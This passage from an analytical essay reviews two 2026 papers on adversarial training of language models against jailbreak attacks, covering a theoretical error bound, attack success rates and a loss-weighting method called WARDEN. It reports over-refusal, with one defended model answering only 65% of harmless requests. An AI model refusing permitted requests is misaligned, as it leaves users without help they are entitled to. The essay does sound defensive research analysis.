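Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why the method works anyway. They analysed a linear transformer, a much simplified relative of a language model, on in-context regression. Its prompt contains N example inputs with their correct numerical outputs, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. A matrix W turns the original inputs into embeddings. During training, an adversary can change each example's embedding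 by up to ε. At test time, the adversary instead changes the original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each, which represents adding a harmful suffix to a prompt.

They proved that the model's average worst-case squared error is at most of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

Here d is the dimension of the embeddings, and σ_min is the smallest of the singular values σ₁, …, σ_d of W, which measure how strongly W stretches the inputs in different directions. For a fixed W, a larger ε in training lowers the bound on errors at test time, even though the two adversaries alter different things.

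The theorem assumes that d is no larger than the dimension of the original inputs, and it applies to a model that minimises an upper bound on the adversarial training loss, starting from specially chosen weights. The constant remains however large ε is, and showing that the actual error falls would require a lower bound on the error. W comes from training, so its singular values may also change with ε. Fu and Wang used ε = 0.05 in their experiments on real models, which makes ε⁴ about 0.000006. In the formula, a value this small would matter only if σ_min were not much larger than 0.05.

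The measurements on language models are separate from the proof. Fu and Wang tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, using six kinds of attack. Continuous adversarial training lowered the success rate of one token-based attack from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 71.2% to 20.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. But the models became less useful. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers to those of a reference model 91% of the time before adversarial training and 16% afterwards.

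Fu and Wang's theory suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful, so they added a penalty for differences between singular values. On Vicuna-7B, the preference rate was 65% with the penalty and 37% without it, but most attacks also succeeded slightly more often with the penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, the preference rate was 30% with the penalty and 46% without it. These comparisons don't isolate the penalty, because the new method also reduced the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1 had little consistent effect. The experiments therefore provide only weak support for the theory.

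Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how training combines the losses of different examples. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to requests on which the model is still vulnerable, using the formula

T · ln(average of e^(loss/T)).

This is close to the ordinary average when T is large, while a small T puts most of the weight on the highest losses. If three requests each have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5, the fourth gets 33% of the weight at T = 10 and 95% at T = 1.

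On Zephyr-7B, four kinds of attack succeeded on average 86% of the time against the original model, 7.5% after continuous adversarial training and 3.9% with WARDEN added. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the success rate to zero, but the model then scored only 65% on a set of simple harmless requests. A defence that refuses too much has the same weakness as a PQ learner that rejects too many inputs.

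The attack tests used 40 harmful requests. If these were a random sample, an attack that never succeeded on them could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. An attacker who designs a new method for this particular model might succeed more often, as happened with many of the image defences.
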